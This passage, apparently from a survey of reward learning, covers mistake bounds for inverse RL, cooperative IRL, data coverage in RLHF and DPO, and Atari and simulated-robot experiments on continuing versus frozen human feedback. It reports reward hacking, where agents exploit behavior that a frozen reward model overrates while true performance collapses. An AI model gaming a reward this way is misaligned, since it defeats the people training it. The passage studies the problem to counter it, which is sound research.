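This shows on which side of a plane through the center the true reward lies. The learner discards the other half and wraps the smallest possible ellipsoid around what is left. With ten features, each cut shrinks the volume by at least 4.4%. But the volume can't shrink forever, because a cut only removes rewards that differ from the true one by at least $\epsilon/2$ in some coordinate, so a small region around the truth always survives. The mistakes must therefore stop, after at most

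$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

of them, which is of order $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$. With ten features and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, whether the learner faces ten thousand tasks or ten million. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee fewer than the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. An adversary can ask about one feature at a time and set the task reward so that the learner's remaining uncertainty splits evenly, which turns every decision into a coin toss.

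A learner can stop making mistakes without having learned the reward. If the same task repeats every day, it can copy the first demonstration and never err again, without gaining any information about $\theta_*$ after the first day. The theory guarantees that its estimate is within $\epsilon$ of $\theta_*$ only when no possible task could cause it to make a mistake.

The bound also relies on a person who examines every proposed policy and notices every serious mistake. Amin and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the person only has to say whether the loss is too large, and that a shortfall the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That defense is weak for safety, which is one of the things $\theta_*$ is meant to capture, because a hazard that nobody notices can still hurt someone. An unjustified objection can also do damage by removing the half of the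 ellipsoid that contains the true reward, which the algorithm cannot restore.

In a more realistic version, the person watches single runs instead of judging whole policies. When the learner takes an action that loses a lot of reward, the person flags it and demonstrates from the state where it happened. A demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state. DAgger collects labels in the states the learner visits for the same reason. Single runs are noisy, so the learner averages a batch of them before each cut. This increases the bound on mistakes by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$, or 100 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

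Later work on online inverse linear optimization, a closely related problem, gives better bounds. In this problem, the learner sees a new set of options each round and the option the person chose, even when its own guess was right. Its regret is the total value it would lose by following its own estimates. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) proves that the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features, however long the interaction lasts, if reward and option vectors have length at most 1. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) bounds the number of mistakes, regardless of the number of rounds, under a margin condition that roughly requires the best option to be clearly better than the others.

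These results assume that the person chooses perfectly, but *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) drops that assumption. Its bound gains a term that grows with the square root of the total value lost through the person's bad choices, so occasional mistakes weaken the guarantee only gradually.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

The person in these proofs demonstrates a task by doing it as well as possible, but someone who knows that a learner is watching may want to act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and observe what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates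 it as it watches the human.

Because the robot and the human share a payoff, the robot works toward the human's goals without taking on the human's appetites. A robot that sees someone crave coffee every morning should make coffee for that person, not try to get some for itself. The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate rule requiring either.

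In their example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and at the start $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. An expert acting as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the human is indifferent between the two and makes 50 of each, so the human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's production.

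The human should make one of each when $1 + 50$ exceeds both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which holds for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. The lone expert makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. This proves that expert behavior is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot assumes it is watching an expert.

The gain in this example comes from choosing the demonstration for its effect on the robot, not from repeated contact, since the human acts only once. Someone could choose a recorded demonstration in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two players can play optimally by considering only the current state and the robot's current beliefs. With repeated contact, a teacher who can see what the robot has understood so far can aim the next demonstration at whatever it has missed, which a recording can't do.

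They also ran a simulation in which an algorithm played the human and a robot used maximum-entropy IRL to learn where the rewards lay on a grid. In the example they illustrate, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human was moderately reliable. If it assumed the human was perfect, many different reward functions predicted the same path, and the teacher had no way to signal which one was right.

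Computing the best pair of strategies requires assuming that the human and the robot can agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Without an agreement, the robot may mistake teaching for a preference and conclude, for instance, that the human likes a place they visited only to point it out. Amin and colleagues add that the game takes place in a single environment, so the ambiguity that their own repeated tasks resolve remains. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need for a perfectly rational human. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human still taught, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the behavior as teaching.

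### A response that nobody has labeled

When people give feedback through comparisons, they judge only the responses they are shown, so the reward model can be wrong about the others. Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in three ways, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. All the stored comparisons are between A and B. A reward model trained on them gets those two right but happens to give C a score of 2, because the data contain no information about C.

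The policy trains against these scores and moves to C. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A to C 27% of the time, but they actually do so 88% of the time. Another thousand comparisons of A with B would not correct this error, but ten comparisons of A with C would reveal it. People would choose A about nine times, while the model predicts about three. A nine-to-one result is about 7,000 times as likely under the true rewards as under the model's. Refitting the model to those ten votes puts C at −1.2, about 2.2 below A, and the policy returns to A.

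The policy produced C because the reward model overrated it, so labeling the policy's current behavior was enough to find the mistake, even if nobody had suspected C in advance. Underrated responses are harder to find. If C were really the best answer and the reward model scored it −5, the policy would rarely produce it, and people judging the policy's output would hardly ever see it.

### What stored comparisons have to cover

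Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which is typically the language model before this stage of training. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives answer C 1% of the time and otherwise splits evenly between A and B. C does not appear in the labeled sample, and the reward model's score for it is off by 3. Training on the mistaken scores raises C's share to about 4% with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, and to 52% with $\lambda = 0.25$. The error on C adds only 0.09 to the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, but it adds 4.7 on the answers of the policy trained with $\lambda = 0.25$.

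The ratio between these two errors is 52, the same as the ratio between C's new share and its old one. Theorists call the largest such ratio the coverage coefficient, $\kappa$, and a small $\kappa$ means that the data cover the policy well. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, bound the damage from an imperfect reward model by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = O(\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

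Here $J$ is the expected true reward minus the penalty, and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. If a separate reward model scores the policy's own samples, $\kappa$ has to be small only for policies near the reference, because the penalty keeps the trained policy there. DPO, which has no separate reward model, needs a bounded $\kappa$ for every possible policy, so the reference policy must give every possible response a nonzero probability.

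DPO needs more because it applies the penalty only to responses in the data. Its loss for a comparison of A with B depends on how much more the policy favors A over B than the reference policy does. If training halves the probability of both, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to C, a response outside the data. Song and colleagues show that this can happen even when the policy fits the comparison of A and B almost perfectly. If the reference policy never produces C, giving C any probability makes the penalty infinite, so the theorem's worst case partly results from how the objective counts such responses. With the same reference policy, a policy trained on its own samples against a reward model never starts producing C, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded.

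Song and colleagues' proof uses no new human judgments. The reward model is trained on stored comparisons and then frozen, and they leave fresh labels to future work. The proof therefore supports on-policy sampling. They also tried adding a penalty to DPO, which they computed on unlabeled samples from the current policy. In a summarization test, this method produced better summaries than DPO alone and stayed closer to the reference policy.

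### Coverage that improves with each round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* includes fresh labels in its analysis. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator compares them, and a DPO update produces the next policy. The proof measures coverage by how much the responses vary in their features, but the idea is similar, in that a policy far from the target seldom generates responses that are informative about the target.

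Any learner that samples from such a starting policy needs about $\kappa$ comparisons before it makes real progress. With fixed data, the remaining comparisons come from the same poor policy, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. A learner that gets fresh labels draws its second batch from a better policy, whose responses cover the target better and are therefore more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor each round until the batch size limits it. The total is about $\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon)$, plus a term of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ that doesn't involve $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, fixed data take on the order of 100,000 comparisons and fresh labels a few thousand. The theorem's constants are large, so these figures only illustrate how the two numbers of comparisons scale.

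The lower bound for fixed data applies to every method that relies only on comparisons of the starting policy's responses. This includes methods that train a reward model on those comparisons and then sample from the current policy without limit, so the advantage in this theorem comes from the new judgments.

The proof assumes that the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that the annotator's preferences are the ones the policy should satisfy, because the policy converges to whatever the annotator prefers. Under these assumptions and one further mild condition, the best schedule uses large batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision is the goal, with smaller batches possible in between.

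In another version of the algorithm, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed mix of prompts and responses. The designer computes this mix before training to keep the worst-case uncertainty about the reward low. The number of comparisons then no longer depends on $\kappa$, and two rounds can be enough. A learner with well-chosen questions may therefore need to refresh its labels only once, although computing the mix requires going through every possible prompt.

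### Whether the learner has to explore

If the learner underrates a response and its policy never tries it, the error remains. The traditional remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses the learner is unsure about, so that the policy tries them. Computing this bonus takes a lot of computation for large models. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can do without the bonus. In each round, the paper's algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a comparison of the two, and refits its estimate of people's preferences. It then adopts the policy that is best under that estimate, with no bonus added.

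This works because the penalty prevents any response that the reference policy gives from disappearing entirely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward gives each response between $e^{-1/\lambda}$ and $e^{1/\lambda}$ times its probability under the reference policy. In the earlier example, half of all sampled responses come from the reference policy, so an underrated C would still come up about once in every hundred comparisons. The learner's total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in rounds adds roughly the same amount. The result also holds for people with circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward function can represent.

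However, the bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* puts the usual setting between 0.01 and 0.1, where the guarantee is very weak. Wu and colleagues tested their result in small simulations with six possible actions and $\lambda = 1$. The greedy learner did almost as well as the optimistic ones, with slightly higher losses in the long run.

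They also prove a companion result for fixed comparisons that cover the reference policy's responses. As the number of comparisons grows, the error shrinks at about the same rate in both results, so their proof isn't evidence that fresh labels beat stored ones. Deliberate exploration is unnecessary, at least under a strong penalty.

### Whether sampling adds information

It is odd that on-policy sampling helps when no person labels the samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point using the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory which states that processing data can't add information about its source. A frozen reward model is derived from the stored comparisons, so its scores for new responses can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons didn't.

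They back the objection with a theorem. Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum. Then training a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or what they cover.

In practice the two-stage method still tends to win. It did in summarization tests by Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the coverage proof with Song, although both methods used the same stored data, starting model and training algorithm. Coverage can't fully explain the gap, which remained even though both methods had the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of examples by adding new prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the computation easier even if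 they add no information. Swamy and colleagues also considered whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, and found that the second stage still improved the policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.

They favor the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than producing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one, a policy must specify the right turn at every junction. A modest number of comparisons may be enough to learn the simple rule for judging while leaving many of the turns undetermined. Reinforcement learning then computes the turns from the rule. This second stage adds no new information, but uses computation to limit the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Ng and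 Russell made much the same argument for inferring a reward instead of copying actions.

If this is right, the benefit should vanish when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They limited the summaries to two words, which left hardly anything to plan, and the second stage improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. They also replaced the preferences with a score that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Computing that score requires the human summary, and anyone who has it can copy it. With this score, the second stage gave no improvement.

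Both results fit the prediction, but they come from one kind of task and one family of models. The explanation also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple reward functions than complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues give reasons to expect this but don't prove it, and they claim only that they tried to refute the hypothesis and failed.

The objection does not apply to fresh human labels, because the inequality concerns processing data one already has, and a new judgment is a new observation of the source. In the example with three answers, the policy could write C a million times and the frozen reward model would score it 2 every time, while ten votes from people would correct the score. A simulated rater trained on the same stored comparisons adds no more information than the frozen model. One with other information about people's preferences can contribute it, but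 also adds its own errors.

The generation-verification gap does not protect against C either. A simple reward model can be wrong about a response it has never seen, and better reinforcement learning will find that response more reliably. On-policy sampling and fresh labels therefore help for different reasons. An experiment can separate their effects by having the policy keep generating its own samples after people stop labeling them.

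## Experiments that stop the feedback early: games and simulated robots

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind stopped human feedback early in two studies using Atari video games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues asked for all the comparisons at the start of training and none afterwards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze a reward model that had already worked well and trained a new agent (a program that acts according to a policy) against it. Game-playing programs have since scored far higher, so the scores from these studies are useful only for comparing methods within the same study.

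### Three processes running side by side

In the system that taught Hopper its backflip, the policy practices, a person compares clips of its recent behavior, and the reward model learns from the answers. These three processes run at the same time, and none waits for the others. Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can prefer one clip, call a tie, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. For every other pair, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the answer, as 1 and 0 for a preference or one half each for a tie. The reward model minimizes

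$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all the pairs. Here $\hat P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability $p$ after an allowance for random answers, which turns it into $0.9p + 0.05$. If $\hat P$ was 0.8 for the clip the person picked, the pair adds 0.22 to the loss, and if it was 0.2, the pair adds 1.61. Because $\hat P$ never falls below 0.05, no answer can add more than about 3, which limits the damage from a slip of the finger.

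Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs. To choose which pairs to show the person, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and picked those on which the three networks' predictions varied most. In some tasks this worked less well than choosing at random, and later methods select queries differently.

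The system shifts the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a constant spread, because their zero point and scale are otherwise arbitrary. Without this step, the size of each policy update would depend on that arbitrary scale.

The rate of questions declines over time. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy flailing about. After that, the labeling rate at frame $T$ is proportional to

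$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T + 2\times 10^6}$$

so it falls to half after 2 million frames and to a tenth after 18 million. Early answers give the policy a usable reward from the beginning, and later ones cover situations that only a better policy reaches. In the Atari games, the reward model learns from only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old ones don't swamp the new.

The researchers also had to keep the simulators from revealing the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Many robot simulators restart when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad, so the researchers replaced the restart with a penalty that the policy had to learn about from comparisons.

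### Results while the feedback continued

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained directly on the true reward. Policies trained with 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, which always picks the clip with more true reward, did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also rewards behavior that usually leads to success.

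Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did better than the simulated rater because they were instructed to prefer a robot standing upright. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers did the rating in two of the eight tasks.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With simulated answers, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider but never matched it in Breakout or Space Invaders. With 5,500 human comparisons, it usually did about as well as with the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that presses buttons at random rarely overtakes anyone,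 so the score gives it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the score.

These experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach the backflip, 800 to teach a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro driver to keep level with other cars. These three behaviors have no scores, and the evidence for them is video.

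### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. In one variant, a simulated rater answered all the questions at the beginning of training, and the policy then trained for the usual time against a reward model that received no further answers. On the robot tasks, this variant and the full system both used 700 answers. On Atari, the variant used 5,000 and the full system used 5,500, a difference too small to matter much.

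The early-only version performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model built from early clips captures only part of the true reward. Maximizing that part can produce bizarre behavior. They conclude that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

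The Pong result probably occurs because an untrained player loses nearly every rally, so its clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but it has little chance to learn that getting the ball past the opponent is good.

This is good evidence that the later answers caused the improvement. Both versions used the same learning algorithm and reward network and nearly the same number of answers, and both policies kept training on their own behavior, so on-policy sampling alone wasn't enough. But the experiment compares continuing feedback with an especially weak kind of fixed data, which shows only beginner play. A fixed set that also included skilled play might have done much better.

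### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert game tester, who played between three and nine episodes of each game. Training went as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It plays the game, and a rater compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons.
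4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards attached.
5. The policy plays for 100,000 steps, the rater compares some new clips, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work for a person. Ibarz and colleagues also tried budgets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The rate of comparisons fell during training, much as in the first study, so about half of those after the first 500 came in the first 12 million steps. The system used a single reward network and picked clips at random, because an ensemble hadn't helped.

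The system can optionally use the demonstrations a second time by pairing each clip from the first batch with a random clip of the expert and labeling the expert's clip as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons without any human labeling. The step resembles IRL in the narrow sense, since the reward model learns from the contrast between the expert's behavior and the learner's.

The scores below are averages with the full budget and a simulated rater. The column for demonstrations plus comparisons includes the automatic ones.

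| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Comparisons only | Demonstrations plus comparisons | Demonstrations plus true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | more labels didn't help | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
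| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random exploration rarely earns points. The rater sees two clips in which nothing good happens and rates them equal, so the reward model learns almost nothing. Continuing feedback can't help with behavior that the policy never produces. A few episodes of expert play helped the agent reach parts of the game where comparisons were informative. In Q\*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

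Demonstrations didn't always help. The expert played Enduro poorly, and imitating that play limited the agent's performance. In Private Eye, imitation alone was hard to beat, and adding comparisons badly hurt performance unless the system also used automatic comparisons. In the other eight games, combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone.

*GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback* (Huang, Juan and colleagues, 2021) later combined demonstrations with ratings of actions as good or bad in six simulated control tasks. Imitation alone did no better than the demonstrations, but the combined method came close to the best possible performance even when the demonstrations were poor.

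### Freezing a reward model that had worked

For their second test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for the same 50 million steps. This fixed reward avoided the weakness of the earlier test because it had been trained on comparisons of both early play and later, more skilled play. The new agent also had the advantage of starting with a reward model trained on all 6,800 comparisons, while the original agents had started with one trained on a small fraction of them.

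The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply as training went on, while the true score collapsed. The agents had found behavior that the reward model overrated, like answer C in the earlier example, and no rater was there to mark it down. Other researchers have since measured the same pattern, called overoptimization, in language models.

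Ibarz and colleagues trace some of these loopholes to timing. A comparison of two 1.7-second clips shows that something good happened in one of them, but not when. The learned reward can therefore match the true score well over a thousand steps and still come a few frames early or late. If the reward model gives credit for reaching toward a key instead of picking it up, an agent could collect reward forever by reaching and backing away. Comparisons also give little information about the size of a difference, since a rater gives the same answer to 10 points against 11 as to 10 against 100.

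The original agents' predicted reward also sometimes rose for a while as their score dropped, especially when the labels contained errors. But when an exploit became common in their play, it also became common in the clips, and the rater marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

The comparison changes slightly more than the feedback, because the new agent also has to learn from a reward model that was trained alongside a different agent. A third condition, in which a new agent used the already trained reward model while a rater continued to give feedback, would have separated the two effects. The samples are also small, with three runs for each original setup and one frozen model per game. The collapses are too large to be chance, but three games out of nine gives only a rough estimate of how often they happen.

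The use of a simulated rater further limits what the experiment shows. The simulated rater uses the game's true score, so it penalizes a worthless trick whenever a clip contains one, whereas a person has to notice the trick first. The researchers could also see the collapse because Atari games keep score. A backflip has no built-in score, so rising predicted reward would have looked like progress until somebody watched the robot. The experiment therefore shows that continuing feedback can correct failures that a rater who knows the task's true goal can see in a short clip.

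### When the raters were people

Ibarz and colleagues also ran each setup once with contractors making the comparisons. The results were similar to those with the simulated rater in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Part of the gap came from the contractors' mistakes, as they gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. When the researchers made the simulated rater err that often, scores in most games barely fell, but the score in Montezuma's Revenge dropped substantially. So few clips from that game were informative that a handful of wrong answers had a large effect.

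The contractors also tried to steer the agent by rewarding steps toward the goal, and this sometimes backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In games that are hard to explore, they favored clips in which the agent seemed to be moving toward a goal. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeats the same fruitless movements.

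Continuing feedback didn't fix these problems, because the reward model was learning what the raters had rewarded. People also gave feedback less often than the simulated rater. They labeled a batch about every six hours, after roughly 1.2 million steps of play, while the simulated rater answered every 100,000 steps. The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from that delay.

Simulated raters remain common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms had been tested with people other than their inventors.

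### Later tests of frozen reward models

The frozen-model test took up half a page of the 2018 paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made it the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent on Half-Cheetah with 2,000 simulated comparisons spread over training, froze the reward model, and trained new agents on it. They ran the first stage ten times per setting and trained five new agents after each run.

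When the first agent practiced more between rounds of questions, it performed better, but new agents later trained with the same reward model performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons caused this. An agent that improves quickly supplies clips of good running but few of the stages between flailing and running. A new agent starts out flailing, and the reward model had little training data for that stage. Christiano and colleagues' early-only version had the opposite gap, because its clips showed beginners and no skilled play.

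The learned reward here didn't carry over to a new agent even in the same situation, whereas Ng and Russell had hoped that such rewards would transfer to new situations. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method like this is really a way of training one policy, with the reward model as an aid. The failure is harmless if only the policy is needed, but it becomes a problem when somebody reuses the reward to train a larger model or a different robot.

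The design of the reward model also mattered. In a grid world with two rooms, the first agent mostly stayed in one, so the comparisons gave little information about the other. A single network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and several new agents pursued them and ended with almost no true reward. Averaging five networks smoothed out these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as its predecessor. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single network, so an ensemble might have made their result less severe. But Christiano and colleagues kept their ensemble in the early-only test, and the results were still poor.

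Fixed feedback does better when it covers a wide range of behavior. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 10,000 clips from agents at 20 stages of training, from early to expert, and then froze the models. They tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. In three environments, new agents trained on some of the learned rewards matched the experts. In others, including Ant and Swimmer, the new agents did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward.

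Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people each give 100 ratings to a fixed set of robot clips, in one or both of two tasks. New agents learned successfully from the resulting frozen rewards, with a small gap between human and simulated ratings.

To get behavior of every quality for both sets of clips, however, the researchers first trained agents on the true reward. Someone who wants to teach a backflip and has no reward function for it can't do that. Continual feedback builds up a similar range of examples as the policy improves, without needing a reward function in advance.

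Continuing to update a reward model isn't automatically safer, either, because updating helps only if the new information is better than the old. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes agents that observe a flawed reward containing a bonus for hacking. With a frozen reward model, training went well where the early data already captured the true reward and collapsed in a task where they didn't. But a model that kept learning from the flawed reward would have learned the bonus too.

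*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence in favor of freezing. Its method starts from a hand-written reward that is partly wrong. In a traffic simulation, for example, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block an on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway could go faster. In each round, a simulated rater compares the current policy's behavior with that of a fixed reference policy, and the learner adds a correction to the reward. The method mostly lowers the reward for behavior that the original overrated and leaves the rest unchanged.

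After the last round, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze the repaired reward and trained new policies on it. The new policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. Longer training did no harm in the first two, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. They therefore recommend training new policies for no longer than the policies used in the repair. Because the frozen rewards had already been through several rounds of feedback on current behavior, these results are better evidence about when feedback can stop than about whether it can be skipped.

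The same study found that when a reward was learned from scratch through continuing comparisons, performance in several tasks swung up and down or declined as more answers came in, because a small change in the reward could change the policy a great deal. Without a true score to check against, a user wouldn't know which version to keep.

Some schedules ask more questions early on without asking them all at the start. Kharyal and colleagues use one for their own method in the tasks with continuing feedback. The rival methods normally space their questions evenly, and they did worse when given the same schedule.

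## Experiments on what to ask and how often

In Christiano and colleagues' study, each contractor worked at a pace of roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. A simulated robot produces far more behavior in that time than a person could judge, so the designer has to decide which clips to show, when to show them, and what kind of answer to ask for. Most experiments on these choices fix the number of answers and compare how well the resulting policies perform.

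### Rules for choosing a question

The simplest rule is to pick pairs of clips at random. Active selection methods instead estimate how much the learner would gain from each answer. Suppose the learner keeps a set of candidate reward functions, each weighted by how plausible it is given the answers so far. Under candidate $\theta$, the person chooses the first clip in a given pair with probability $p_\theta$, and $\bar p$ is the weighted average of these probabilities across the candidates.

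Ensemble disagreement, the rule Christiano and colleagues used, takes the separately trained reward networks as the candidates and picks the pairs with the largest variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[(p_\theta - \bar p)^2\right]$$

A cheaper rule needs only one network. It picks the pairs whose answer is hardest to predict, as measured by the entropy

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p\log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

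which is 1 bit when the prediction is an even split and 0 when it is certain.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced a rule called volume removal. Each answer multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. If the person picks the first clip, a share $1-\bar p$ of the total weight disappears, and if they pick the second, a share $\bar p$ does. The rule picks the question with the largest expected loss of weight:

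$$\bar p(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

The learner in this study also designed the two trajectories instead of choosing them from recordings. In simulated driving, it approached the right reward faster than learners that didn't actively select their questions.

### When the person can't tell the options apart

Entropy and volume removal depend only on $\bar p$, and both are highest at an even split. But a prediction can be evenly split either because the candidates disagree about what the person wants or because they all agree that the person will find the options about equally good. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the second case with a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Using volume removal, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second.

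To see what goes wrong in a simplified version, suppose the person's ideal speed is 2 m/s with probability 60% or 8 m/s with probability 40%. The reward falls by 1 for every m/s away from the ideal, and the person answers according to the noisily rational formula with $\beta = 1$.

| Question | Picks slower option if ideal is 2 m/s | Picks slower option if ideal is 8 m/s | Overall chance of picking slower option | Volume removed | Information gained |
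|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 55% | 45% | 51% | 0.500 | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s? | 99.8% | 0.2% | 60% | 0.480 | 0.95 bits |

Entropy and volume removal both select the first question because its answer is less predictable, but we learn little from the answer. If the person picks 4.9, the probability that they like slow movement rises from 60% to 65%, and if they pick 5.1, it falls to 55%. If they pick 2 m/s on the second question, the probability rises to 99.8%.

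The last column of the table is the quantity that Bıyık and colleagues propose to maximize, the expected information gain:

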